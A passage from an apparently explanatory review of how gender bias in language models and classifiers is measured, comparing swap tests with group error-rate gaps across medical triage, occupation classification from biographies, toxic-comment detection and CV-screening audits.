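| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Three of the five models changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when there was nothing left to swap as they did after a swap, so for them a flip rate above 5% is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. The comparison is imperfect because deleting a patient's age may also make the ratings less stable. For Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1-Nano, the swap caused more flips, though some may be reactions to a new name rather than to gender.

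DeepSeek-V3.1 shows how unrelated flips can mask a bias. Its flip rate was nearly the same in both conditions, but the flips after a swap mostly went against women. The ratio of 2.15 implies that about 766 of its roughly 1,120 flips made the woman's case less urgent and about 356 made the man's less urgent. If the direction were random, each number would be close to 560 and would rarely differ from it by more than about 35, so instability alone cannot explain the split. Among patients with chest pain, the split was 91 to 10.

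Editing name and gender separately helps locate the source of the bias in the two models where Young and Matthews found it most clearly.

| Edit | DeepSeek-V3.1 flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1 ratio | Gemini-3-Flash flip rate | Gemini-3-Flash ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | – | 18.5% | – |

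Replacing one woman's name with another woman's, or one man's with another man's, is this audit's closest equivalent to a harmless rewording. In DeepSeek-V3.1, these swaps caused almost as many flips as changing the gender did. But changing the gender alone still clearly shifted results against women, and a gender-matched name strengthened that shift.

The Gemini results are harder to interpret. Changing only the name or only the gender caused more flips than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's ratings are more stable when the name matches the stated gender. However, they ran the name-only and gender-only edits through a different online service from the original texts, which may have caused some of the flips.

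The lack of a rewording baseline also affects their findings on prompts. When they told the models to ignore patients' demographics, the flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews conclude that the instruction made these models more sensitive to gender, but it may only have made their ratings less stable, especially in the Mistral model, whose flips remained almost evenly balanced between women and men. In GPT-4.1-Nano, the balance shifted to a ratio of 0.80, with more flips going against men.

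A hospital would have missed DeepSeek's bias if it had relied on a common group measure, which compares admission rates for women and men whom the model rated equally urgent. DeepSeek's rates never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points, and no model in the audit did better on this measure.

### Doctors as the comparison

Gourabathina and colleagues compared models with doctors. Their benchmark contains 6,232 versions of 1,954 medical cases. It uses the same four kinds of edit and the same three questions as MedPerturb. Ten physicians provided 7,356 sets of answers, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three physicians who had read the original version.

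The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the question of whether the patient should see a clinician. It covers only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit.

| | After gender swap | After emphatic language |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −3.0 | −8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −23.1 | −21.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | +1.4 | +0.6 |
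| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.8 | −15.7 |

These results are good evidence that several models are less stable than doctors. They are much weaker evidence that the models react specifically to gender, because adding words such as "really" and "very" worsened the results about as much as the gender swap did, and more in GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two columns cover different sets of cases and emphatic language is not a neutral paraphrase. GPT-4o, which made the edits, may also have changed more than its instructions allowed.

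A fall in accuracy does not show which gender fares worse, so Gourabathina and colleagues compared accuracy on cases that originally described women and cases that originally described men, before and after the swap. Most of the gaps were not significant. The main exception was MedGemma-27B, which was 8.5 percentage points less accurate on the women's cases when asked whether the patient should see a clinician.

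The model did worse on cases about women, and it still did 5.5 points worse on those same cases after the swap, when they described men. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the gap should have reversed. The more likely cause is something else in those cases, such as the complaints they describe. Comparing the two groups without a swap would have shown the gap but could not have ruled out the stated gender as its cause.

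### Whether the baseline is too strict

A paraphrase can change the meaning of a text, and in medicine even a slight change may matter. A "fairly intense ache" is arguably a little worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a careful doctor might respond to the difference. If paraphrases have real effects of this kind, the gender swap has to change the model's output by more than a reaction to surface wording would, so a true gender effect can go undetected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning.

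The added sentence about a family member partly answers the objection because it leaves the patient's own description intact. The gender edits had no significant effect compared with that baseline either. Testers can also have people check the paraphrases, or try several kinds of harmless edit to see whether the conclusion depends on which kind they use.

Small samples also limit what these comparisons can show. Suppose that among 100 cases, ten flip only after the gender swap and five flip only after the paraphrase. If both edits were equally likely to cause each of these 15 flips, the gender swap would still cause ten or more of them about 15% of the time. The MedPerturb re-analysis had 100 cases and a much stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its result means that the effects of gender and rewording were indistinguishable,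 not that gender had no effect.

In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence detected moderate effects that the flip rate, which compares only labels, almost always missed. The flip rate did worst when a model gave nearly everyone the same answer, as the smaller Llama model did when it recommended a test or referral in 99 of the 100 original cases. Without access to probabilities, a tester needs many more texts.

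### When the cause is instability

One can also object on moral grounds to subtracting the effect of rewording. If a model rates a woman's chest pain as less urgent than a man's identical chest pain, she waits longer, even if a different adjective might have had the same effect. Taken literally, the change-one-thing test in *Bostock* also makes no allowance for the effect of rewording, so it is not clear that an employer could defend a hiring decision that flipped with the pronoun by showing that the classifier also reacts to synonyms.

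This objection is right about individual decisions, and it is a reason to report the raw flip rate as well as how far it exceeds the rate for paraphrases. A model that changes 12% of its urgency ratings after a trivial edit is a poor basis for deciding who sees a doctor first, whatever the cause. But if the flips go against women and men equally often, they are arbitrary and don't put either gender at a disadvantage overall.

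Deleting the patient's name, age and gender removed DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women but did not make its ratings consistent. The ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 because neither version of a case described a woman any more. The model still gave the two copies different ratings in 11.9% of pairs, so a patient's place in the queue would have continued to depend partly on chance.

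## Classifiers that ignore pronouns but still err differently by gender

To find out whether a classifier that passes a swap test also treats women and men alike, researchers have to run both a swap test and a group comparison on the same classifier. This requires real, correctly labeled texts about women and men. Most of the evidence comes from Bias in Bios, which provides them.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

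De-Arteaga and colleagues built the dataset from web pages collected between 2014 and 2018. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, took the occupation from that first sentence and deleted the sentence. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography, typically about 70 words. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns, so the data cover only people described as "he" or "she". The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers.

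The researchers trained three kinds of classifier. The first, a bag-of-words model, uses only the set of words in a biography. The second averages word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The third is a neural network that processes the words in order. They trained each one twice, once on the full text and once with the person's first name, the pronouns and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms" deleted.

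With the full text, all three classifiers tended to recognise a smaller share of whichever gender was in the minority in an occupation. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the men who were surgeons but 54.5% of the women, a true-positive-rate gap of −16.5 points. As a result, women were only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly.

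De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a swap test, removing first names and swapping the other gender markers. The table shows how often the predicted occupation changed, and the correlation between the true-positive-rate gap and the share of women in an occupation, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Classifier | Flip rate | Correlation, full text | Correlation, markers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
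| Bag of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Deleting the gender markers narrowed the gaps and barely affected overall accuracy. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and they still followed the gender make-up of the occupation. Yet a classifier that only receives texts without these markers is bound to pass a pronoun-swap test.

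The rest of the text still indicated gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations, a neural network predicted the person's gender from the edited biographies with 68.2% accuracy. Even if that were the highest accuracy possible, the formula 2a − 1 would allow an average gap of up to 36 points. The most useful words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", none of which the researchers had deleted. The occupation network trained without markers also gave "women" more weight than the one trained with them, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the pronouns.

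A classifier can still use gender markers that were deleted only from its training texts. When the researchers gave full biographies to the network trained without markers, it put a lot of weight on "she", a word absent from its training texts. They attribute this to its word embeddings, which were learned from other web text and already contained information about "she".

### Turning off the gendered words

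Chen and colleagues separated the effect of gendered words from everything else by adjusting a classifier after its training. They used a bag-of-words classifier, in which every word has a weight for every occupation. To score a biography for "surgeon", the program adds up the surgeon weights of the words in it, apart from a constant:

Score = (sum of weights on ordinary words) + w × (sum of weights on gendered words)

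In the classifier as trained, w is 1. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Train the classifier on Bias in Bios.
2. Find the weights on pronouns and gendered titles.
3. Multiply those weights by w and leave all the others alone.
4. For each value of w, calculate two gaps in each of the 28 occupations.

One of the two is the true-positive-rate gap between women and men, or group gap for short. The other, the swap gap, uses a female and a male version of every biography in the occupation:

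Swap gap = P(correct | female version) − P(correct | male version)

When w is 0, the gendered words don't affect the score, so the two versions of each biography get the same score and the swap gap is zero in every occupation. The group gap was still nonzero in most occupations. These remaining gaps must come from the ordinary words, as with the "led" classifier.

Larger values of w generally widened both gaps, and negative values reversed their direction, so both measures detect bias that comes from gendered words. When Chen and colleagues raised only the weights on female words, the two gaps changed in similar ways across occupations and differed mainly in their starting values. This fits the idea that the group gap combines a pronoun effect and a text effect, and that only the pronoun effect changed.

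In some occupations, the unadjusted classifier favoured women by one measure and men by the other. A minus sign means that women, or the female versions, did worse.

| Occupation | Group gap (points) | Swap gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 |
| Psychologist | +3.6 | −0.3 |
| Poet | +2.8 | −1.0 |
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 |

A tester who relied on the swap gap would see almost no problem with DJs, although the classifier missed far more of the women than the men. For pastors, a tester who only compared error rates by gender would miss the problem. The classifier recognised women slightly more often than men, but changing a pastor's biography from male to female made a correct answer 8.8 points less likely. Something else in the women's biographies must have offset the penalty on the gendered words.

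### The same comparison in BERT and ALBERT

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two larger language models, BERT and the related model ALBERT. They kept each biography's first sentence but blanked out the job title, which gave the models more information and brought their accuracy to about 95%.

In nearly every occupation, the swap gap was closer to zero than the group gap. Among DJs and pastors, one of the models again favoured one gender by the group gap and the other by the swap gap. To get one figure for all 28 occupations, Chen and colleagues used the root mean square, which squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel. By this measure, BERT had a group gap of 7.5 points and a swap gap of 1.5. The figures for ALBERT were 7.9 and 2.6.

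Some of the difference is probably statistical noise. The swap gap compares two versions of the same biographies, but the group gap compares different people, and some occupations include few women or few men. De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data contained about 350 rappers, a quarter of the total. If one in ten of them were women, chance alone would typically shift the share of women that an unbiased classifier recognised by about 7 points. But Chen and colleagues found that the gaps follow the gender make-up of the occupations, which this kind of noise would not cause.

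### Training on swapped copies

A developer whose classifier fails a swap test can train it to pass. Counterfactual data augmentation applies the same swap to each training text and adds the swapped copy to the training data with the same label. For example, a surgeon's biography that contains "He trained in Boston" appears again with "She trained in Boston", also labelled "surgeon". Female and male markers are then equally common in every occupation, so they don't help predict the occupation.

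Chen and colleagues compared this with methods for reducing the group gap. Oversampling adds examples of the under-represented gender in each occupation, and undersampling removes examples of the other gender. Reweighting keeps every text but changes its weight. Women are the subjects of about 46% of all the biographies but 15% of the surgeons' biographies, so each female surgeon's biography would get a weight of about 3 (46/15) and each male surgeon's about 0.6 (54/85).

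The table gives the results for BERT, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Group gap (points) | Swap gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 1.46 | 95.64% |
| Swapped copies | 6.5 | 0.14 | 95.65% |
| Oversampling | 6.2 | 0.81 | 95.69% |
| Undersampling | 5.3 | 0.60 | 94.95% |
| Reweighting | 4.6 | 0.38 | 95.51% |
| Oversampling and swapped copies | 5.5 | 0.12 | 95.67% |
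| Undersampling and swapped copies | 4.7 | 0.13 | 95.09% |
| Reweighting and swapped copies | 4.6 | 0.15 | 95.78% |

Swapped copies cut the swap gap by about 90% but the group gap by only 13%. The 13% reduction may be due to chance, because the group gap varied by about a point between training runs. In ALBERT, the reductions were 92% and 7%. A buyer who saw only the swap results would think that the developer had almost eliminated gender bias.

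Reweighting cut BERT's group gap by 38%. Adding swapped copies did not lower the group gap further, but it reduced the swap gap from 0.38 to 0.15 points. The combination did well on both measures without reducing accuracy, although a group gap of 4.6 points remained.

The two methods probably differ because only reweighting gives more influence to the wording of the women's biographies. A swapped copy has the same ordinary words and label as the original, so the link between those words and the occupation doesn't change. Among surgeons, the men's biographies still outnumber the women's by almost six to one, and the classifier still learns mainly from how men's biographies describe surgery.

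The effect of the copies also depends on when a developer adds them. Chen and colleagues tested Zari, a version of ALBERT whose developers had used swapped copies in its original, general training. After ordinary fine-tuning on the biographies, Zari had a group gap of 8.4 points and a swap gap of 2.8, no better than plain ALBERT.

*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) reports a much larger effect on the group gap. Swapped copies made with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 13.3 to 5.5 points in a classifier that sorted biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. In a toxic-comment classifier, the gap fell from 12 points to 1.

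These results don't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues'. Tokpo and Calders deliberately unbalanced the training data so that women's biographies made up only 12% of one of the two classes. In such data, "she" is a strong clue to the class, and a classifier that learns to use it will have a large pronoun effect that the swapped copies can remove. BERT's swap gap on the ordinary dataset was only 1.5 points to begin with. Tokpo and Calders did not report a swap test, so we can't tell from their study how much of the gap came from the markers.

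Swapped copies can also damage a model when developers use them for general training. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, measured how often a model scores a meaningful continuation of a sentence higher than a meaningless one. For BERT, training on swapped news commentary reduced this from 79.9% to 68.4%. When they had a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences with more context, and discarded the 30% about which BERT was most uncertain, the figure was 78.7%. Training on these richer copies did about as well as training on plain swapped copies on the group gap in Bias in Bios. They also ran a swap test, but on a model fine-tuned separately to judge whether sentences were similar, so the swap-test and Bias in Bios results describe different classifiers.

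### Toxic comments

In toxicity classification, the two kinds of measure can conflict. Chen and colleagues used online comments that mention women or men, so gender here means the gender of the people mentioned, not the writer. They fine-tuned BERT to flag toxic comments and compared how often it flagged comments about each gender. The gaps below are in percentage points, and a plus sign means BERT flagged comments about women, or the female versions of swapped comments, more often.

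| Training method | Group gap, all comments | Swap gap, all comments | Swap gap, toxic comments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 | +2.33 |
| Swapped copies | −3.02 | +0.25 | +0.36 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | +1.44 | +4.92 |
| Undersampling and swapped copies | −1.90 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| Reweighting and swapped copies | −1.76 | +0.33 | +1.08 |

With ordinary training, BERT flagged comments about women less often than comments about men, but changing a comment from male to female made BERT slightly more likely to flag it. Training on swapped copies reduced the swap gap but slightly widened the group gap. Reweighting halved the group gap but doubled the swap gap among toxic comments. Only the combined methods improved on ordinary training in all three columns.

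A perfect classifier would have a group gap of about −2.1 points here, not zero, because annotators judged 10.0% of the training comments about women toxic and 12.1% of those about men. Reweighting moved the gap past −2.1 to −1.44, which is no better than −2.79 because both are about 0.7 points from the correct value.

Garg and colleagues had found a related trade-off several years earlier, using identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim" instead of pronouns. The penalty they added during training has an adjustable strength, λ:

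Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (difference between the two versions)

A larger λ gives more weight to passing the swap test during training. In the next table, the swap gap is the average absolute change in score when the swap is applied to harmless comments. The two group gaps measure how much the classifier's success rate varies between comments that mention different identities.

| Training method | Swap gap | Group gap, harmless comments (points) | Group gap, toxic comments (points) |
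|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Same placeholder for every term | 0.000 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 4.1 | 11.2 |

The methods that brought the swap gap close to zero also halved the group gap on harmless comments but widened the group gap on toxic comments by 2 to 3 points. This is probably because these classifiers miss insults that depend on the identity term, and some groups probably receive more of those insults than others. The mildest penalty halved the swap gap and slightly narrowed both group gaps, so the trade-off appeared only when Garg and colleagues reduced the swap gap to nearly zero.

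Swapped copies worked far less well here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the classifier had to learn to treat dozens of terms alike instead of a few pairs of pronouns and titles.

The placeholder classifier passed, but it gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a toxicity score of 0.61, so a moderation system with a threshold of 0.5 would remove both harmless sentences. With the strongest penalty, both scored 0.14.

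### Editing the model's internal numbers

Lemberger and Saillenfest switched the gender information in BERT's internal representations of the biographies instead of in the text. Unlike a word swap, this edit can alter proxies for gender such as style.

The edit changed an occupation classifier's predicted probabilities by 0.088 on average. It also revealed much the same confusions as a word swap. For example, the classifier mistook some women surgeons for physicians but identified them correctly after the edit. The edit revealed eight of the ten most affected pairs of occupations that De-Arteaga and colleagues had listed.

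Lemberger and Saillenfest then added the edited representations to the training data, as a developer might add swapped copies.

| Training data | Average change after the edit | Average group gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original representations | 0.088 | 7.0 | 79.3% |
| With edited copies added | 0.003 | 6.0 | 79.1% |
| With the gender part removed | 0.000 | 5.9 | 79.1% |

The effect of the edit almost disappeared, but the gap between groups fell by only about a point. This wider swap test therefore has much the same weakness as a pronoun swap.

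Part of the explanation is that removing the gender part makes the average representation of all women equal to that of all men, while the group gap is measured within one occupation. The averages for women surgeons and men surgeons can still differ. Even where they match, one group may fall on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold more often. The edit also misses nonlinear clues to gender. Lemberger and Saillenfest used BERT without fine-tuning it on the biographies, so a fine-tuned model might behave differently.

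The edit is not always a good substitute for changing the text either. Lemberger and Saillenfest used artificial sentences about people's emotions to compare it with a real swap. When the classifier's training data were balanced, it predicted the same emotion after the edit as after the swap in 83% of cases. Agreement fell to 72% when the training data linked joy with women, so the edit was less reliable when there was a strong bias to find.

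Newer models also mix gender with occupation internally. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal representations of four large language models that separates words such as "she" and "he". A first name moved towards the female end when the text mentioned a nurse and towards the male end when it mentioned a comedian. This makes it harder to edit gender without also changing occupation. A name's position along this direction was only a weak guide to how biased the model's predictions would be.

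### Large language models

Few studies seem to have both swapped gender and compared errors for women and men in the same large language model. Yang and colleagues swapped gender in a test on professors and nurses but did not compare women with men. An and colleagues put 470 first names into a fixed set of biographies and asked four models for the person's occupation, using more than 12 million prompts. For occupations with a gender stereotype, the models were right more often when the name's gender matched the stereotype. Because this test swapped names within the same biographies, it did not compare results for women's and men's own biographies.

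Other studies report only a group measure. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on a smaller version of Bias in Bios. The model classified 76% of the women and 69% of the men correctly, but the root mean square of the gender gaps in individual occupations was 28.5 points. That is nearly four times the figure for BERT in Chen and colleagues' study. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model and gave it the first sentence of each biography. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also measures true-positive-rate gaps on this dataset, using a small Qwen model that chooses between the correct occupation and one alternative.

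*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) prompted 16 open models with 30,000 of the biographies and measured the share of one gender's predictions that would have to change for women and men to have the same mix of predicted occupations. This share was 28.3% for one small Qwen model, which had an accuracy of 47.1%, and 13.3% for SmolLM2-1.7B, which had an accuracy of 28.7%. The smaller gap does not make SmolLM2-1.7B fairer, because a model that often guesses wrongly can hide real differences between women's and men's jobs.

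Software may be one reason researchers seldom combine the two measures. The toolkit *LangFair* (2025) offers swap-based measures for generated text and recommendations but group measures for classification. A developer who follows that division would not run a swap test on a classifier.

It is unclear whether the pattern in BERT and ALBERT also holds for today's larger models. The test's logic is the same for models of any size, but the remaining gender gap in models that pass might vary with size.

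### Whether the texts explain the gap

A defender of a classifier with a group gap can reply that women's and men's texts differ, and that the classifier is only responding to their content. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that women and men may describe themselves differently or have different specialisations within an occupation. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that different causes can produce the same disparity. Supporters of swap tests therefore argue that a group comparison can't establish whether gender is the reason for a gap.

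The reply works when we measure how often the classifier assigns each label. In Bias in Bios, women are more often nurses and less often surgeons than men are, and a perfect classifier would reproduce that difference. The toxic comments are similar.

This argument is much weaker against a true-positive-rate gap, which is measured only among people who have the occupation. A woman who is a surgeon should be classified as one, whatever kind of surgery she does. If the classifier misses her because most of the surgeons in its training data did other kinds of surgery, the difference in specialisation explains the error, but the classification is still wrong and a recruiter searching for surgeons will not find her.

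The defender could answer that some biographies contain too little information for anyone to identify the occupation, and that this is more common in one gender's biographies. Chen and colleagues noticed that even people struggle with some of the biographies without the first sentence. When they restored that sentence without the job title, BERT still had a group gap of 7.5 points.

Reweighting provides better evidence because it reduced BERT's gap to 4.6 points using the same biographies, while accuracy fell by only about a tenth of a point. The wording of the test biographies therefore can't explain the whole original gap, and at least some of it came from how Chen and colleagues first trained the classifier. The remaining 4.6 points could reflect missing information, sampling noise or a bias that reweighting did not remove. Asking people to identify the occupations from the same texts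 would help narrow this down by showing whether they also miss more of the women who are surgeons.

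## Audits of language models that score job applicants

Employers who use a language model to rate job applicants can seldom check whether the ratings are correct, because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done the job. This rules out most comparisons of error rates like those made on Bias in Bios. Researchers have instead returned to the method used in audits of employers, presenting the same CV once as a woman's and once as a man's.

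### How these audits work

Labour economists call these audits correspondence experiments and use "audit study" for research in which actors attend interviews, as Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain in the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. Researchers usually signal the applicant's gender with a first name, but some studies add a line such as "Gender: Female", put pronouns after the name, or tell the model directly that the applicant is a woman. They may then ask the model to score one CV, choose between two, or suggest a salary.

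Some researchers use real CVs with the personal details removed, and others generate synthetic ones. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, built more than 14,000 synthetic CVs to represent the Mexican labour market and switched only the applicant's perceived gender. In an early audit of GPT-3.5, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had the model score CVs under 32 names. In a second experiment, they had it write CVs for people with such names, because applicants use these tools too.

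### *Automating inequality?*

*Automating inequality?*, published online in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, combines the two stages. A team at Bocconi University in Milan had registered the plan two years earlier as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024). The plan lists three conditions: the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or told nothing about gender.

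Six models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model and occupation. Models then rated how suitable the candidates were and recommended pay. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, names the six as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, and gives these results:

| Outcome | Occupations | Women compared with men |
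|---|---|---|
| Suitability score | Under 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Suitability score | Over 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Suitability score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
| Passing a simulated first screen | Under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points less likely |
| Recommended pay, gender stated | All 98 | 1.6% lower, or about $79 on $5,000 a month |
| Recommended pay, gender stated | Largest pay gaps between men and women | Up to about $186 a month lower |

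A tester who looked only at the average score would have passed these models. Suppose, for illustration, that women scored 2.7% lower than men in 20 of the 98 occupations, 2.7% higher in another 20 and the same in the other 58:

Average gap = (20 × (−2.7) + 20 × 2.7 + 58 × 0) / 98 = 0

The root mean square of the same gaps, in which positive and negative values do not cancel, is 1.7%. The average also depends on which jobs the tester includes. Testing the same model on mostly building trades would show a bias against women, while testing it on mostly care work would show a bias against men. The model's bias in favour of women who apply to be nurses is also irrelevant to a firm that hires only electricians.

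In SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School remarks that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. That may overstate the result, since the reported gaps are at the two ends of the range. But those gaps cancel out in the average, which is reason enough for auditors to test one occupation at a time, as Carrasco Farré recommends.

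Testing each occupation separately takes more data, and 98 tests would produce some false alarms by chance. Grouping occupations by their share of women, as the table does, avoids most of this problem and still shows the pattern.

The differences in recommended pay did not cancel out in the same way, because women received lower figures on average. A model can therefore pass the test on one output and fail it on another, even with the same applicants and CVs.

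### From a small score gap to a shortlist

Carrasco Farré calls the effects small, but how much a 2.7% difference affects an applicant depends on the employer's cutoff score. If scores follow a bell curve and half of the men pass the first screen, a pass rate 4.8 percentage points lower for women means that women's scores are about an eighth of a standard deviation lower.

The table applies that same shift to stricter screens.

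| Share of men who pass | Share of women who pass | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.2% | 10% lower |
| 20% | 16.8% | 16% lower |
| 5% | 3.9% | 22% lower |

The gap in percentage points shrinks as the screen gets stricter, but women's relative disadvantage more than doubles. These figures are only illustrative, because the bell curve is an assumption, but they show why an auditor needs to know how many applicants the employer plans to interview before deciding that a score gap is harmless.

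### The label and the wording

The Bocconi team also separated two sources of the gap. One was the stated gender itself. Changing only that on a finished CV changed the models' scores, which is the effect a swap test detects. The other source was the CVs' wording. Models writing for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

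Suppose a model gives a CV written for a man a score of 80 when the applicant is labeled a man and 79 when the applicant is labeled a woman. It gives a CV written for a woman a score of 78 when the applicant is labeled a woman. Swapping the label on the first CV shows a gap of one point, but the woman who used the software to write her CV scores two points lower than the man. The differences between these invented scores correspond to the pronoun effect and the text effect in the earlier formula, with a statement of gender in place of the pronoun.

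The wording of the CVs also revealed the applicant's gender. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, then trained a program to guess whether a model had written each CV for a woman or a man, and it was right 81% of the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues' program was right 68.2% of the time on real biographies without pronouns, even though these still contained words such as "husband" and "mother". The two figures are consistent with models exaggerating the differences between women and men, but do not prove it, because the texts and programs were different. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that 81% is not the accuracy an employer would achieve with real applicants.

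An accuracy of 81% allows a gap in selection rates of up to 62 percentage points, by the formula 2a − 1. The gap in the simulated screen was 4.8 points even in the most male-dominated jobs. The CVs contained plenty of information about gender, but the models' scores depended on it only slightly.

### Telling the model to be neutral

An employer's easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Bot Mutiny reports that asking the models to be gender-neutral left much of the bias in place. They responded much more strongly when told to favour women, which raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España.

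Giving the models detailed information about a candidate's education and experience worked better at the writing stage, where it made women's and men's CVs more alike, but it did not remove the bias in scoring. Models may fill the gaps in a vague request with stereotypes, and a detailed request leaves fewer gaps.

All the experiments were in English, and no employer acted on any of the scores. The experiments measure what the models do with invented applicants, as do most of the studies with contrary results.

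### Studies that find an advantage for women

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on entry-level jobs. They generated about 361,000 CVs (VoxDev, *AI in hiring*) with randomly varied work experience, education and skills. Random assignment makes qualifications equal on average across groups, so the researchers did not need to match CVs one by one. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores.

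The result for Black men shows that biases can also cancel out within a gender when an audit pools groups of men that the model treats differently. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) also found a disadvantage for Black men in their audit of embedding models, which rank CVs by how closely they match a job description.

The clearest preference for women appeared when models had to choose between two candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then repeated each comparison with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 showed a significant preference for women.

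To relate this figure to a flip rate, consider what can happen to one pair of CVs. If the model chooses the same CV both times, one woman and one man win. If it follows the woman's name, two women win, and if it follows the man's name, two men win. Therefore:

Share of women chosen = 50% + ½ × (share of pairs where the woman wins twice − share where the man wins twice)

A result of 56.9% means that the difference in brackets is 13.8 percentage points, so exchanging the names changed which CV won in at least 13.8% of the pairs. The true flip rate was probably higher, because any pairs in which the man won twice would have offset pairs in which the woman won twice.

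Most of the models also showed a substantial preference for the candidate listed first. That preference could not explain the 56.9%, because each name appeared once in each position. But in a test that always listed the man first, a model that chose the first CV 60% of the time would appear to favour men even if it ignored gender.

Rozado checked the CVs themselves by replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". Several models slightly favoured A. When Rozado gave each label equally often to the women's and men's CVs, the models chose the two groups of CVs at the same rate, which is good evidence that the names had caused the earlier preference.

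Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference for women in Japan in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They converted 60 real CVs into the standard Japanese format and had five models rate each CV from 1 to 10 for two jobs, under 12 women's and 12 men's names. The CVs scored 0.162 points higher on average under women's names. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and also clear in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was not significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

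The 60 CVs came from an earlier benchmark in *JobFair* (2024), in which Wang, Wu and colleagues found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. Gaebler and colleagues changed names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs and found that models slightly favoured women and candidates who were not White.

### Equal chances of worse jobs

*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), by Rochana Chaturvedi and Sugat Chaturvedi, offers contrary evidence. According to eWeek, they used 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and had mid-sized open-source models choose between equally qualified women and men in more than 40 million simulations. Most of the models reproduced gender stereotypes about jobs and recommended women for lower-paid roles, according to the researchers' summary quoted in *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men*.

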